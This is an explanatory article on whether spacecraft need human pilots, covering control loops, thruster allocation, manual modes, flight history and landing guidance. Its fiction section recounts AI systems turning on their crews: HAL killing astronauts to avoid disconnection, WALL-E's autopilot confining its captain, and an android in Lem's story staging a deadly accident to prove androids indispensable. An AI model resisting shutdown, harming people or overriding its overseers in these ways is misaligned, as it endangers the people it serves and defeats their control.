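# Whether spacecraft still need human pilots when AI can fly them

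## What flying a spacecraft involves, and what "manual" control means

Piloting a spacecraft means controlling where it goes and which way it points. On crewed missions, computers do most of this work. Orion, the NASA capsule that took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 on the Artemis II mission, flies itself for most of a trip. So does Starliner, the Boeing capsule that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Both also have hand controllers, because NASA requires that the crew be able to take over. Engineers have begun to train neural networks to do the flying that hand-written software does now. Whether spacecraft still need a human pilot depends heavily on what "pilot" means, since the word covers several tasks that a designer can assign separately.

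### The control loop

Engineers call the work of flying guidance, navigation and control, or GNC, and it runs as a loop. Martel, in *Optimal 6 Axis Command of a Space Vehicle*, sets out the loop of the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship that the European Space Agency funded to supply the station. Other spacecraft go through much the same stages. Suppose that a capsule closing on a docking port has drifted ten centimetres to the left:

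1. Sensors take measurements. Gyroscopes register rotation, star trackers photograph the stars to find which way the craft points, and cameras or lasers measure the distance to the port.
2. Navigation software merges these noisy readings into a state estimate, its best figures for position, speed, rotation and attitude (the direction in which the craft points). The ten-centimetre error shows up here.
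3. Guidance software compares the estimate with the planned path and sets the next target, say a slow slide to the right.
4. The control law converts the gap between target and estimate into a wanted push and a wanted turn.
5. Jet-selection software works out which thrusters can deliver that push and turn, and how long each should fire. The ATV's computer does this once a second.
6. Valves open, the thrusters fire and the craft moves. The sensors register the new motion, and the loop starts again.

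A mistake early in the loop affects every later step. If the navigation software puts the port half a metre from its true place, even a perfect controller will steer to the wrong spot. A human pilot has the same problem, because pilots usually read range and closing speed off a screen fed by the same software. In *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, its standard for craft that carry people, NASA (2023) warns that nobody can fly safely by hand without tools such as displays, video, instruments and windows.

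### How many numbers it takes

A rigid craft has six degrees of freedom. It can move along three axes (forward and back, left and right, up and down) and rotate around three (pitch, yaw and roll).

Describing a spacecraft's motion takes more than the six numbers needed for its position and orientation, because a controller also has to know how fast these are changing. Position, velocity and rotation rate take three numbers each. Orientation, or attitude, usually takes four, in a form called a quaternion, which brings the total to 13. Three angles would be enough, but every three-angle description fails at certain orientations, so engineers accept the extra number. *Time-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2025) describes a docking controller that combines these 13 numbers with six control inputs, three for pushing and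 three for turning, in a list of 19.

Two equations govern how the numbers change. Sato, Patel and Subbarao (2026), in *Optimal Thruster Configuration for 6-DOF Control of a Small Satellite*, give them for a craft in low orbit, leaving out small disturbances. For position r,

d²r/dt² = −(μ/r³) r + f/m

where μ stands for the strength of the Earth's gravity, m for the craft's mass and f for the force from its thrusters. The gravity term makes orbital flight unlike driving. A push forward raises the orbit, and a higher orbit takes longer to complete, so a pilot who thrusts straight at a distant target ahead can end up falling behind it. For rotation rate ω,

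I (dω/dt) + ω × Iω = τ

where I describes how the craft's mass is spread out and τ is the turning force, or torque. Because of the middle term, a craft spinning about one axis can begin to turn about another with no thruster firing at all.

Starliner has 28 small manoeuvring thrusters, according to NASA (2024) in *NASA, Boeing Complete Second Docked Starliner Hot Fire Test*. If each thruster is either on or off, there are 2^28, or about 268 million, possible firing patterns at any instant, not counting differences in how long each thruster burns.

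That figure overstates the difficulty of flying by hand. However many thrusters fire, their combined effect on a rigid spacecraft consists of three components of force and three of torque. A person or a computer has to choose those six values. Working out which thrusters will produce them is a separate problem that has already been solved.

### From six commands to 28 valves

The solution is control allocation, the calculation that turns a wanted push or turn into commands for individual thrusters. Shertzer (2001), in *Control Allocation for the Next Generation of Entry Vehicles*, describes it as sharing out control among redundant actuators, meaning devices with overlapping effects. Martel writes the problem as

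Ax = b

Here b holds the six wanted numbers, x holds a firing time for each thruster, and each column of the matrix A records the push and turn that one thruster produces. The ATV has 28 small jets and uses 20 of them in normal flight, so there are six equations with 20 unknowns and usually many solutions. A thruster can only push, so no firing time may be negative. *Efficient Solution for Thrust Distribution of Simultaneous Forces and Torques*, by Cols-Margenet, Tsumura and Ogo, defines the task as finding the non-negative solution that burns the least fuel. NASA's *Control Jet Placement on Spacecraft* (1969) had already applied linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to the choice of jets.

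On the ATV, the standard method needed an estimated 128 milliseconds of computer time, more than the designers could spare. Martel's alternative uses the fact that a least-fuel solution to six equations never requires more than six jets. There are 38,760 ways to choose six jets from twenty, but 283 of them are enough to give the least-fuel solution for any push or turn. The engineers stored those 283 sets in advance with part of the arithmetic already done. Each second, the computer calculates firing times for every stored set and chooses the one with no negative times. This takes 30 milliseconds and about 80 program instructions. Because only six jets fire in a cycle, the greatest available force was 30 per cent below what the full set of jets could deliver.

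Because each thruster pushes in only one direction, a craft also needs more thrusters than it has degrees of freedom. Moving back and forth along a line takes two, one facing each way. In general, a craft needs at least one more thruster than it has degrees of freedom, so six degrees require seven thrusters. Sato and colleagues checked this on a cube-shaped satellite with 24 possible thruster positions. None of the 134,596 six-thruster layouts gave full control, but 48 of the 346,104 seven-thruster layouts did. Adding thrusters beyond seven reduced the thrust required. To produce a standard set of twelve pushes and turns, the best seven-thruster layout needed 68 newtons of thrust in total, while the best twelve-thruster layout needed 30. Using more than twelve thrusters did not reduce the total further.

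Thrusters above the minimum also serve as backups. When one is unavailable, its column is removed from A and the software has to use the others. The ATV carries separate tables for ten configurations, some with as few as 15 thrusters. Starliner had this problem in 2024, when its computer turned off five thrusters during the approach to the station, according to The Space Review.

### What the pilot's hands command

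Orion's cockpit splits control of the six numbers between two controllers. NASA's guide *How to Fly NASA's Orion Spacecraft* explains that a grip in the pilot's right hand rotates the capsule, and a second controller beside the screens moves it forward, back, sideways, up or down. Flight software then determines which of 24 thrusters to fire, and when, so the pilot does not choose thrusters. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew the capsule this way for 41 minutes in deep space, using one thruster mode with six degrees of freedom and another with three. The human-rating standard takes the same approach to engines, explaining that a crew member probably could not work the individual valves that meter propellant but can use a throttle that moves several of them together.

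So "manual" flight usually still runs through a computer, and how much the computer does varies a good deal.

Direct command comes closest to what films show. The thrusters fire while the pilot holds the stick over, and the craft then keeps moving until the pilot fires the other way. In a pulse mode, each push of the stick changes the craft's speed by a small, fixed amount. Stephens, Vos and colleagues, in *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*, had ten astronauts dock a simulated Orion this way. With the station holding still, a coarse pulse changed the capsule's speed by 0.01 feet (3 millimetres) per second and a fine one by half that. This counted as manual docking even though the astronauts controlled only the capsule's sliding motions and the autopilot kept its attitude within half a degree throughout.

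With rate command, the pilot uses the stick to set a speed of rotation, and software fires the thrusters needed to reach it. In the lunar-lander simulator that Kramer, Dugan and colleagues describe in *Handling Qualities Assessment of Manual Lunar Landing with Display Augmentation*, full deflection meant 12 degrees per second, and when the pilot let go, the software held the lander at its current attitude. In a second mode, the stick set an angle of tilt, up to 20 degrees, which moved the lander sideways. When the pilot released the stick, the lander levelled itself and kept its horizontal speed.

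A drawback of this help is that thrusters fire without the pilot's command. Attitude-hold software lets the craft drift within a narrow band and fires the thrusters when it reaches the edge. In *Handling Qualities Implications for Crewed Spacecraft Operations*, Bailey, Jackson and Arthur quote a test pilot who said, "I don't feel like I'm really in control."

In retargeting, the person gives the autopilot a new destination and the autopilot flies there, without the person steering with the stick. Bailey and colleagues report that every crew that landed after Apollo 11 moved its touchdown point at least once during the approach, and one crew did so 18 times, before taking over by hand for the last few hundred feet.

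Under NASA's definition, the stick modes count as manual control, but retargeting alone would not. NASA defines manual control as the crew's ability to "bypass automation in order to exert direct control" over a system or operation. For a flight path, that means the crew can fly any path the flight control system is capable of. A cockpit that lets the crew choose only among options from the automated guidance does not qualify. By the same reasoning, retargeting would not qualify because the guidance software still steers.

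At a minimum, the definition requires only that the crew can bypass guidance, stage three of the loop. They can still rely on the control law and jet selection, so rate command qualifies. The version NASA calls most robust is a separate flight control system that avoids failures in guidance, navigation and control together. With only the minimum, a pilot can correct a bad plan but cannot control the spacecraft if the flight control computer stops working. Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024) describes a demonstration for that kind of failure on that year's Starliner flight. The crew turned the capsule towards the stars to show that they could establish its attitude by hand if all three flight computers were out.

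### Four jobs under one word

Bailey and colleagues quote an older description of the aircraft pilot as the person who decides what to do, compares what is happening with what should happen, and supplies the corrections. For spacecraft it helps to divide the work into four jobs:

- Stabilising: keeping the craft's attitude steady, with corrections every second or faster.
- Following a path: staying on a given line at a given speed.
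- Choosing the path: picking the landing site, the docking port or the route.
- Deciding whether to continue: judging whether to go on, wait, back away or go home.

Crews and computers already split these jobs in different ways. In the Orion docking tests, software stabilised the capsule while an astronaut followed the path. On the Apollo approaches, software did both, and the crew chose where the path ended. A job can also pass from one to the other partway through. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* describes Artemis II's 70-minute docking rehearsal, in which Orion turned itself around to face a spent rocket stage and stopped about 300 feet away. Victor Glover then flew it closer by hand.

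"The AI flies the ship" can also mean several things. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Some of the resulting programs command torque or thrust directly. Others send a target velocity to a conventional controller, or choose the spacecraft's next task and leave the flying to other software.

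People can have different amounts of control over each job. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person acts or approves. (Simulator researchers also use the term to mean only that a real person is flying the simulator.) With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, when an uncrewed craft approaches a crewed one, NASA wants the crew to be able to send at least three commands: hold, continue and break away. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

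These labels fit individual tasks better than whole spacecraft. NASA does not require manual steering during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch. The rocket can stray so little from its planned path without breaking up or overheating that a pilot could only copy what the guidance system was already doing. The crew may therefore be out of the loop for steering, but at the same time they must be able to trigger an abort, which separates the capsule from the rocket. The vehicle must also trigger an abort by itself when it detects an impending catastrophe.

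In NASA's usage, "automated" means a machine rather than a person controls the craft, while "autonomous" means the craft can operate without help from Earth. A craft flown by hand behind the Moon, out of radio contact, would be autonomous but not automated.

Whether spacecraft need human pilots therefore depends on the job, the phase of flight and the mission. The phase affects how much time a person has to act. At the 0.1 feet per second of the Orion tests, the last 20 feet before docking take more than three minutes, long enough for a person to notice a problem and discuss it, whereas a failing rocket may leave too little time for anyone to react. Help from the ground also depends on the mission, since a crew in Earth orbit can usually consult engineers within seconds, while a crew near Mars would wait many minutes for an answer.

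## Why science fiction puts a person at the controls in a crisis

Screenwriters, like spacecraft engineers, let software do most of the flying, but they have a character take over in a crisis. *Plot-Demanded Manual Mode*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia TV Tropes, lists dozens of cases from films, novels, comics and games. In these scenes, everyone will die unless some system works, a fault stops it from working automatically, and a character has to operate it by hand. The scenes have little else in common, and the person contributes something different in each.

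### What the human supplies in four films

In George Lucas's *Star Wars* (1977), rebel pilots fly along a trench in the surface of a space station and try to fire torpedoes into an exhaust port two metres wide. Each fighter has a targeting computer that shows when to fire. The squadron leader uses his and misses. Luke Skywalker hears his dead teacher's voice, switches his computer off and hits the port. Luke was already steering by hand, so he takes over only the aiming and timing of the shot. He turns off a working computer because he has the Force, a supernatural sense that no real pilot can draw on.

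In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a ship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in an antenna part, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it and discuss disconnecting HAL. HAL kills one of them, along with three crew members in hibernation, and shuts the other, Dave Bowman, outside in a small pod. NPR's *It's Man Vs. Machine In 'Digital Apollo'* (2008) reprints the dialogue in which HAL tells Bowman the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Bowman opens an emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, crosses the gap without a helmet and pulls out HAL's memory modules. He does hardly any flying in this crisis, but he needs the authority to remove the computer from command, a door he can open without its help, and hardware he can reach.

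Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014) comes closer to piloting. A scientist named Mann tries to dock a stolen shuttle with the mother ship after a robot has disabled the automatic docking. He gets a poor seal and opens the hatch anyway. The blast wrecks part of the ship and sets it spinning at more than sixty turns a minute, falling towards the planet below. Cooper, the pilot of another craft, decides to dock with it. His robot co-pilot, CASE, tells him this is impossible, but Cooper matches the spin by hand and docks. Beforehand, he tells CASE to take the stick if he blacks out, so he evidently thinks the robot could fly the manoeuvre, even though CASE would not have chosen to attempt it.

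In Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008), the autopilot of a space liner has a secret order never to return to Earth. When a living plant shows that Earth can support life again, Captain McCrea wants to go home, and the autopilot confines him to his quarters. McCrea stands up from his hovering chair and switches the autopilot to manual. He uses the wheel only to level the tilting ship. Once the plant is in the ship's detector, the liner takes everyone home automatically. McCrea chooses where the ship goes, which he could have done equally well with a working voice command.

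### A commander against his android crew

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote a story about whether spacecraft still need human pilots. In "The Inquest", from his 1968 collection about a spaceship pilot named Pirx, a company hires Pirx to command a ship with a mixed crew of humans and androids. Nobody tells him which are which, and he has to judge whether the androids are fit to fly.

In Oramus's account of how the test ends (*The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx*, 2016), an android named Calder contrives an accident that would kill the humans and let the androids save the ship, proving androids indispensable. His plan depends on Pirx giving orders, but at the worst moment Pirx does not know what to say and stays silent. Calder has to improvise, makes one mistake after another and dies, and the human pilots fly home.

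Lem claims that a machine that reasons perfectly from other people's commands can fail when a person hesitates. This is odd evidence for human pilots, because Pirx contributes no skill. Oramus quotes the critic Jerzy Jarzębski as saying that all of Pirx's successes "are based on chance". Lem doesn't divide people neatly from machines either, because a second android, Burns, knows that his kind lacks intuition and helps Pirx defeat Calder.

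Soviet cosmonauts made a similar complaint in the same decade. Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Manned Space Program* describes engineers who drilled crews in programmed actions until the actions became automatic, and cosmonauts who objected that they had to work "like an automaton". In March 1965 Alexei Leonov could not get back into his airlock after a spacewalk because his suit had ballooned. The rules required him to report the emergency and wait for instructions. Instead, he lowered the suit's pressure without asking and went in head first, against procedure. Gerovitch credits the mission's success to Leonov's failure to act like a perfect machine. A spacewalk is not piloting, but Leonov is a better example than Pirx because he worked out what to do and did it.

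Lem later reversed the argument in "Ananke" (1971), in which a new ship crashes while its computer is landing it on Mars. According to Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, Pirx traces the crash to Cornelius, a retired commander whose superiors had stopped him flying because of his obsessive personality. Cornelius had gone on to train the landing software with the same obsessiveness, and the checks he taught it to make overloaded the computer at the critical moment.

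Lem's arguments make these two stories somewhat less exciting. Reviewing the English edition, Kirkus Reviews called them "not so much fiction as rather pedantic reflections" on artificial intelligence, and found the one about the Mars crash talky and motionless.

### Why the computer fails on cue

An automatic docking gives a film-maker little drama. The computer recalculates its thruster firings every second or so, the ship drifts in, and the latches close. Even if the docking goes wrong, no character on screen has made a mistake.

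Putting a person at the controls lets the audience see a choice being made. When Luke stops using his targeting computer in *Star Wars*, the display swings away from his face and the rebel controllers ask him what is wrong. The danger also has to make sense to people who know nothing about orbits. Lucas shows an experienced pilot miss first, so viewers know the shot is hard. In *Interstellar*, Nolan shows two rotating spacecraft, and anyone can see whether they are turning together. Cooper has already overruled the robot CASE, so he would be at fault if the docking killed everyone.

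These stories need an oddly precise breakdown, one that disables the automation but leaves the pilot with working engines, hand controls and a few minutes to use them. In *Interstellar*, Mann's accident tears the ship open but leaves a docking port intact. On a real capsule, a fault serious enough to stop the autopilot might also disable the hand controls, because the pilot's commands usually pass through the same flight computers.

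Sci-fi Interfaces, a blog about the design of controls in films, points out that an aircraft yoke controls only roll and pitch. It has no input for yaw or for moving sideways or up and down. Film-makers still put yokes in spacecraft because audiences instantly recognise the pilot's seat.

*Full automation in Star Trek will probably never happen*, an article on the fan site Redshirts Always Die, argues that Star Trek's ships have large crews because viewers do not want to watch a disengaged character while the computer fights the battle. It counts at least 25 Star Trek stories in which machines or programs go rogue or cause serious conflict by doing what their makers programmed them to do.

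But a story can stay tense even when the computer is right, because the drama comes from the fight over control. In Danny Boyle's *Sunshine* (2007), sunlight starts a fire in the garden that supplies a ship's oxygen. The computer takes control from the crew and turns the ship back behind its heat shield, which kills the captain, who is outside making repairs. A reader commenting on Sci-fi Interfaces points out several moments when the crew wrongly overrule a computer that had the situation under control.

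### Ships that fly themselves, and a ban on thinking machines

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich spacefaring society, do without human pilots. Every starship has a Mind, an AI far beyond human ability. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), his background essay to the books, likens the Mind to the ship's brain and ranks the people aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". They can ask for a detour to watch a supernova, and even the most arrogant ship will pretend to listen. This resembles the retargeting that Apollo crews did, except that the ship can decline. Flying by hand survives as a rather embarrassing hobby. A determined megalomaniac may want a private starship with no AI in control, but most of his neighbours will think it wasteful.

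Banks kept the drama by making the ships into characters, so their Minds make the choices, take the risks and bear the blame. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* treats machines as the protagonists of his novel *Excession*, and quotes another critic, David Pattie, on human characters who are subsidiary to a plot that the Minds play out over their heads. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, is more wary of the Minds. Tens of millions of people may live on one ship, and its Mind governs their whole world, which is far more power than a human pilot of the same ship would have.

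In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), humans guide starships because thinking machines are banned. People destroyed the machines thousands of years before the novel opens, and their scripture now forbids anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind. A guild of navigators takes a drug called spice, which lets them see far enough into the future to find a safe course. One character explains that people who handed their thinking to machines fell under the power of other people who owned the machines. Herbert does not suggest that the machines navigated badly. The ban leaves everyone dependent on the navigators, who have a monopoly on travel between the stars, and on the one planet that produces spice.

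### What each excuse assumes

Writers have a few types of reasons for not letting the computer fly the ship, and each depends on a claim that an engineer could in principle check.

| Why the computer cannot fly | Example | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | *Final Space* (2018): a sun's heat destroys a ship's navigation system | A fault can stop the automation and spare the hand controls |
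| Hacked | *Battlestar Galactica* (2003): an enemy disables a fleet through its navigation software, and an old ship without a network survives | An attacker can reach the automatic system but not the manual one |
| Too predictable | "The Inquest" | People act better than machines when events depart from the plan |
| Untrustworthy | *2001*, *WALL-E* | The machine may pursue aims the crew reject, and the crew can still remove it |
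| Forbidden | *Dune* | People can do the work without such machines, at a bearable cost |

Damage is the easiest excuse to believe, since sensors and computers do fail. But it works only if someone can tell that the automation has failed and can do better without it. TV Tropes lists two stories in which people fail at this. In the comic *Y: The Last Man*, a flight attendant tries to land an airliner after its pilots die, and it crashes. She later realises that the automatic landing system was already set and would probably have prevented the crash. In an episode of *Blake's 7*, the crew have to manually fly a ship designed for computer control, and each correction upsets something else until they lose control.

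The risk of hacking is a reason for manual control only if the manual controls bypass the computer that could be hacked. If the control stick sends its signals through that computer, an intruder can override the pilot and may also be able to falsify the distance shown on the pilot's screen.

Predictability is a weakness when an opponent can exploit it. Docking involves no opponent, and the crew wants the capsule to be as predictable as possible. Where surprise helps, a programmer can add randomness. Lem makes a more serious version of the claim, that machines improvise badly. Whether this is true depends entirely on the machine and the emergency.

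HAL appears to be an excellent pilot, which makes him more dangerous. People who distrust a machine's aims need human oversight, with a way to overrule the machine or shut it down, but that doesn't require anyone to steer. A legal ban doesn't depend on how well the machine flies. Of the five excuses, then, only damage, hacking and poor improvisation give a crew a reason to practise flying by hand.

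### The astronaut's image

Screenwriters and space agencies both inherited the daring aviator as their hero. A chapter by David Mindell in the same NASA history collection as Gerovitch's begins with Michael Collins of Apollo 11, who as a young man admired the stunt pilot Roscoe Turner. Turner flew with a pet lion, and in Howard Hughes's film *Hell's Angels* he piloted his own aeroplane, which was disguised as a German bomber. Collins wrote that his own generation "flew with a rule book, a slide rule, and a computer".

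Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, thinks the loss of glamour had practical effects. People who share a difficult skill gain prestige from it, form a profession and decide who may join. Engineers threaten that prestige when they build the skill into a machine, so the decision whether a pilot or a machine lands the ship is partly about status.

IEEE Spectrum's *The End Of The Cult Of The Astronaut* describes how NASA promoted its astronauts as national heroes and sent them on world tours. The agency began calling its crew vehicles "spacecraft" instead of "capsules" to signify the pilot's mastery, and engineers laid out the controls and displays with the pilot in mind. During Apollo, some engineers proposed landing a lunar module without a crew before risking people, but managers refused. The module could land automatically, but the pilots on all six landings switched that feature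 off.

People soon turned Apollo 11, the best known of those landings, into a story. Neil Armstrong was praised for a triumph of human over machine, according to the publisher's description of *Digital Apollo*, Mindell's 2008 book. NPR introduced the book with the scene of Bowman and HAL at the pod bay doors, and TV Tropes lists the landing as a real-life example of its manual-mode trope.

According to Gerovitch, Soviet engineers avoided the word "pilot" and preferred "spacecraft guidance operator". Konstantin Feoktistov, an engineer who became a cosmonaut, called a man who did nothing but control the craft "an unjustifiable luxury". But a few weeks after his flight in 1961, Yuri Gagarin wrote to a senior air force commander that only pilots were capable of spaceflight. Later in the decade Vasilii Mishin, who ran the Soviet lunar programme, reduced the manual tasks on its planned lander.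 Gerovitch suspects that, besides safety, Mishin wanted civilian engineers from his own bureau to have less to learn, so that they could compete with military pilots for the seat.

### The Shuttle and Buran

One of Mindell's examples is the Space Shuttle, the winged craft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. It had an automatic landing system, but a person was at the controls for touchdown in all 133 of its landings from orbit. In March 1982 the automatic system flew part of one approach, and the commander took over before touchdown. For most of its career, the Shuttle could not have landed without a crew, because someone in the cockpit had to lower the landing gear. Mindell writes in IEEE Spectrum that NASA made sure of this because it feared that automation "might undermine the primacy of the astronaut".

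Mindell cites no document for that motive, and engineers had a safety reason for having the crew lower the landing gear. Nobody could raise it again in flight, and a false command to lower it during the hottest part of re-entry would have destroyed the orbiter. His statement that the Shuttle could not fly uncrewed also needs correcting. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA developed a cable that connected the remaining cockpit switches to the computers, so that controllers on the ground could land a damaged orbiter with nobody aboard. Shuttles carried it from 2006 and never needed it. The correction also partly supports Mindell, because if a cable was enough to make an uncrewed landing possible, the obstacle had not been large.

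The Soviet Union made a different choice with its own shuttle, Buran. On 15 November 1988, Buran took off from Baikonur with no crew, circled the Earth twice and landed itself on a runway in a strong crosswind, within a few metres of the centre line. Test pilots had made about two dozen flights in a jet-powered copy to prepare for it, and the designers meant later missions to carry crews. Buran never flew in space again, but that one landing showed that computers of the 1980s could land a winged orbiter, something NASA's pilots went on doing by hand for another 23 years.

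National character is probably too simple an explanation for the difference between American and Soviet attitudes to automation. *Technological Determinism Goes Aloft* describes an American programme that began with a struggle against automation and a Russian one that favoured it from the start. Gerovitch considers the usual picture of complete Soviet reliance on automation too simple, since engineers, pilots, managers and politicians argued over it flight by flight. Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote after Apollo 8 that automata could be a hundred times more perfect than man and still never replace him. He added that fully automated ships might be right for the future, once communism had triumphed everywhere.

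### The engineering case for early pilots

Ponomareva (1998), in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration*, explains the early division of labour between crew and machine largely by weight. She trained in the first group of women cosmonauts but never flew. The first Soviet crewed craft, Vostok, weighed 4.5 tonnes in orbit, so its designers could duplicate nearly every vital system except the braking engine and leave the cosmonaut to monitor. The American Mercury weighed between 1.3 and 1.8 tonnes and had little room for backup systems, which made it less reliable. The only way to make it safer was to give the astronaut manual controls as a backup. When guidance failed on the first flights, astronauts had to use those controls.

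Ponomareva also thinks tradition played a part. American spacecraft grew out of aviation, where engineers trusted pilots, while Soviet spacecraft grew out of artillery and rocketry, which had no crews on board. But she considers the American choice better engineering. Gemini crews controlled rendezvous and docking, and their skill compensated for unreliable parts. Soviet designers kept trying to perfect automatic docking for the Soyuz, and Ponomareva says this is why they fell behind in the later 1960s.

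She had a stake in the argument, and she overstates the failures when she writes that none of the first test dockings succeeded. Two uncrewed Soviet craft docked automatically in April 1968. But the crewed flights that Gerovitch recounts mostly support her. In October 1969, the automatic approach system on Soyuz 8 failed about 1,000 metres from its target. In August 1974, the system on Soyuz 15 got the distance to a space station wrong and accelerated when it should have braked, nearly causing a collision.

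Ponomareva's account and Mindell's fit different decades. Mercury's automation often broke, and the capsule had no room for a second copy. By the time of the later Shuttle flights, Buran had landed itself, so unreliable computers no longer explain as much. Pride and habit are more plausible explanations for those flights, along with ordinary caution about changing a method that worked.

Film-makers usually leave out the ground controllers, who also played a part in the Soviet flights. When the automatic system failed on Soyuz 8, the crew asked permission to approach by hand. While they waited, the two ships drifted to about 3,000 metres apart, too far for a manual attempt. Gerovitch argues that the real contest was often between the crew and the engineers on the ground, who exercised control through the automation.

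The person at the controls did not always do better either. After Soyuz 15, Soviet planners gave cosmonauts control of the last 200 to 300 metres of the approach. In October 1977 the crew of Soyuz 25 flew this stretch by hand and almost touched their station, but turned away because they mistook the docking port for the station's underside. They had never seen the port from that angle in the simulator. Several more attempts failed and used up most of their propellant. After that, Soviet crews normally docked automatically and took manual control only if the automatic system failed.

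## How conventional autopilots land and dock spacecraft

Spacecraft now usually dock automatically with the crew in reserve, the arrangement Soviet planners chose after Soyuz 25. The software is mostly conventional: engineers derive its rules from the equations of motion instead of training it by trial and error. Learned controllers are newer and have flown much less. Conventional autopilots have landed rocket boosters on Earth hundreds of times, and they dock most of the ships that visit the International Space Station. Their record on the Moon is much worse, though steering has rarely been the problem.

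### When to light the engine

A spacecraft that lands using its engines has to reach zero height and zero speed at the same moment. Starting the burn too early wastes fuel, because the engine spends longer holding the craft up against gravity. If the burn starts too late, the craft hits the ground still moving.

Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation*, work through the landing of a 1,905-kilogram craft on Mars. It starts 1,500 metres up, falling at 75 metres per second, and its engine can push with at most 13,258 newtons. Leaving aside its sideways motion, school physics gives the latest moment to light the engine:

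1. Full thrust slows the craft by 13,258 / 1,905 = 6.96 metres per second, every second. Martian gravity takes back 3.71, which leaves 3.25.
2. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2a. From 75 metres per second, that is 75² / (2 × 3.25), or about 865 metres.
3. The craft cannot wait until it is 865 metres up, because it gains speed as it falls. With the engine off, it reaches 88 metres per second at a height of about 1,204 metres, and stopping from that speed takes all 1,204 metres.

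The engine therefore has to light within 3.6 seconds of the start and burn at full thrust for 27 seconds. If it lights one second too late, the craft hits the ground at about 35 metres per second, or nearly 130 kilometres an hour. Because the craft gets lighter as it burns fuel, the engine can light slightly later than this, but a one-second delay beyond that limit still leads to about the same impact speed. Designers plan to light the engine earlier and keep some thrust in reserve.

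A Falcon 9 booster, the reusable lower stage of SpaceX's main rocket, has less room for error because it cannot hover. It is nearly empty when it lands, and even one engine at its lowest setting produces more thrust than the booster's weight. If the booster stopped ten metres above the pad with the engine running, it would start to climb again.

### Choosing the whole path

The Mars lander also begins two kilometres to one side of its target, with a sideways speed of about 85 metres per second. Its guidance software has to choose how hard to push, and in which direction, at every moment until touchdown. Engineers call this powered-descent guidance. Without the small effects of the planet's rotation, the problem is to minimise

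∫ ‖T‖ dt

subject to

dr/dt = v

dv/dt = g + T/m

dm/dt = −α‖T‖

ρ_min ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ ρ_max

Here r is the craft's position, v its velocity, m its mass and g the pull of gravity. T is the thrust, which has both a strength and a direction, and ‖T‖ is its strength. The first line adds up the strength of the thrust over the whole flight. The engine burns fuel in proportion to that strength, with α as the constant of proportionality, so minimising the total also minimises the fuel used.

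At full thrust this engine burns about six kilograms of fuel a second, so the 400 kilograms on board would last 67 seconds. The landing that uses the least fuel takes 75 seconds, so the engine must run below full thrust for part of it. The craft also may not tilt its thrust more than 40 degrees from vertical, exceed 500 kilometres an hour or come in so low that it might hit a hill, and it must reach the target with zero speed.

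Nearly all of this is routine for a computer, but the minimum thrust, ρ_min, is harder to handle. Rocket engines burn unsteadily when throttled down too far, so this one cannot run below 4,971 newtons.

### The slack variable

A minimum thrust causes trouble because it makes the set of allowed thrusts non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A hollow shell is not convex, because a line across it passes through the hole. The allowed thrusts form part of a shell, with a hole where the thrust would be too weak. For example, the lander may push at minimum thrust while tilted 40 degrees to the left or to the right. The average of those two commands is an upright push of about 3,800 newtons, which is too weak for the engine to deliver.

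With a convex problem, software can improve a path a little at a time without getting stuck, because a path that no small change can improve is the best one there is. According to Malyuta and colleagues, the software finds the best path if any path exists, proves that none exists otherwise, and finishes within a known number of calculations. Non-convex problems have no such general guarantees, and a program might still be searching when the craft reaches the ground.

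Lossless convexification removes the hole by adding one more unknown at each moment, a slack variable σ. The thrust limits become

‖T‖ ≤ σ

ρ_min ≤ σ ≤ ρ_max

and σ replaces ‖T‖ in the fuel equation and in the total to be minimised. In effect, σ is the thrust that the craft pays for in fuel, and ‖T‖ is the thrust it gets. The craft must always pay for at least the minimum but may take less. Plotted with σ as an extra dimension, the allowed set is now a solid cone with its tip cut off, which is convex.

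This easier problem allows things that no real engine can do, such as burning enough fuel for 4,971 newtons of thrust while producing none. But engineers used Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from control theory, to prove that under certain conditions the path that uses the least fuel never does this. On that path ‖T‖ equals σ throughout, so the solution to the easier problem also solves the hard one, which is why the method is called "lossless".

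In the Mars example, the lander stays at exactly its minimum thrust from about 40 to 70 seconds, although the easier version of the problem would have allowed less thrust. *Exact Solutions to a Class of Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2026) includes a landing from 700 metres in which the engine could accelerate the craft at up to 10 metres per second squared. The slack variable and the true value differed by about 10⁻¹⁰.

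The term T/m is still a difficulty because it divides one unknown, thrust, by another, mass. Engineers usually solve this by treating thrust per kilogram and the logarithm of the mass as the unknowns instead. The thrust limits then become curves, which the software replaces with simpler curves that are accurate to within a few per cent and err on the safe side.

The proof applies only when the craft is modeled as a point and a faster controller is assumed to handle its attitude. In the Mars example, it also requires that the craft reach its speed limit only for isolated instants. For harder problems, software can start from a rough path, solve a convex approximation that is accurate near that path, and repeat from the improved result. This method has weaker guarantees but can still be fast. *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026) applies it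 to a lunar lander, where it takes 5 to 15 rounds, each lasting milliseconds.

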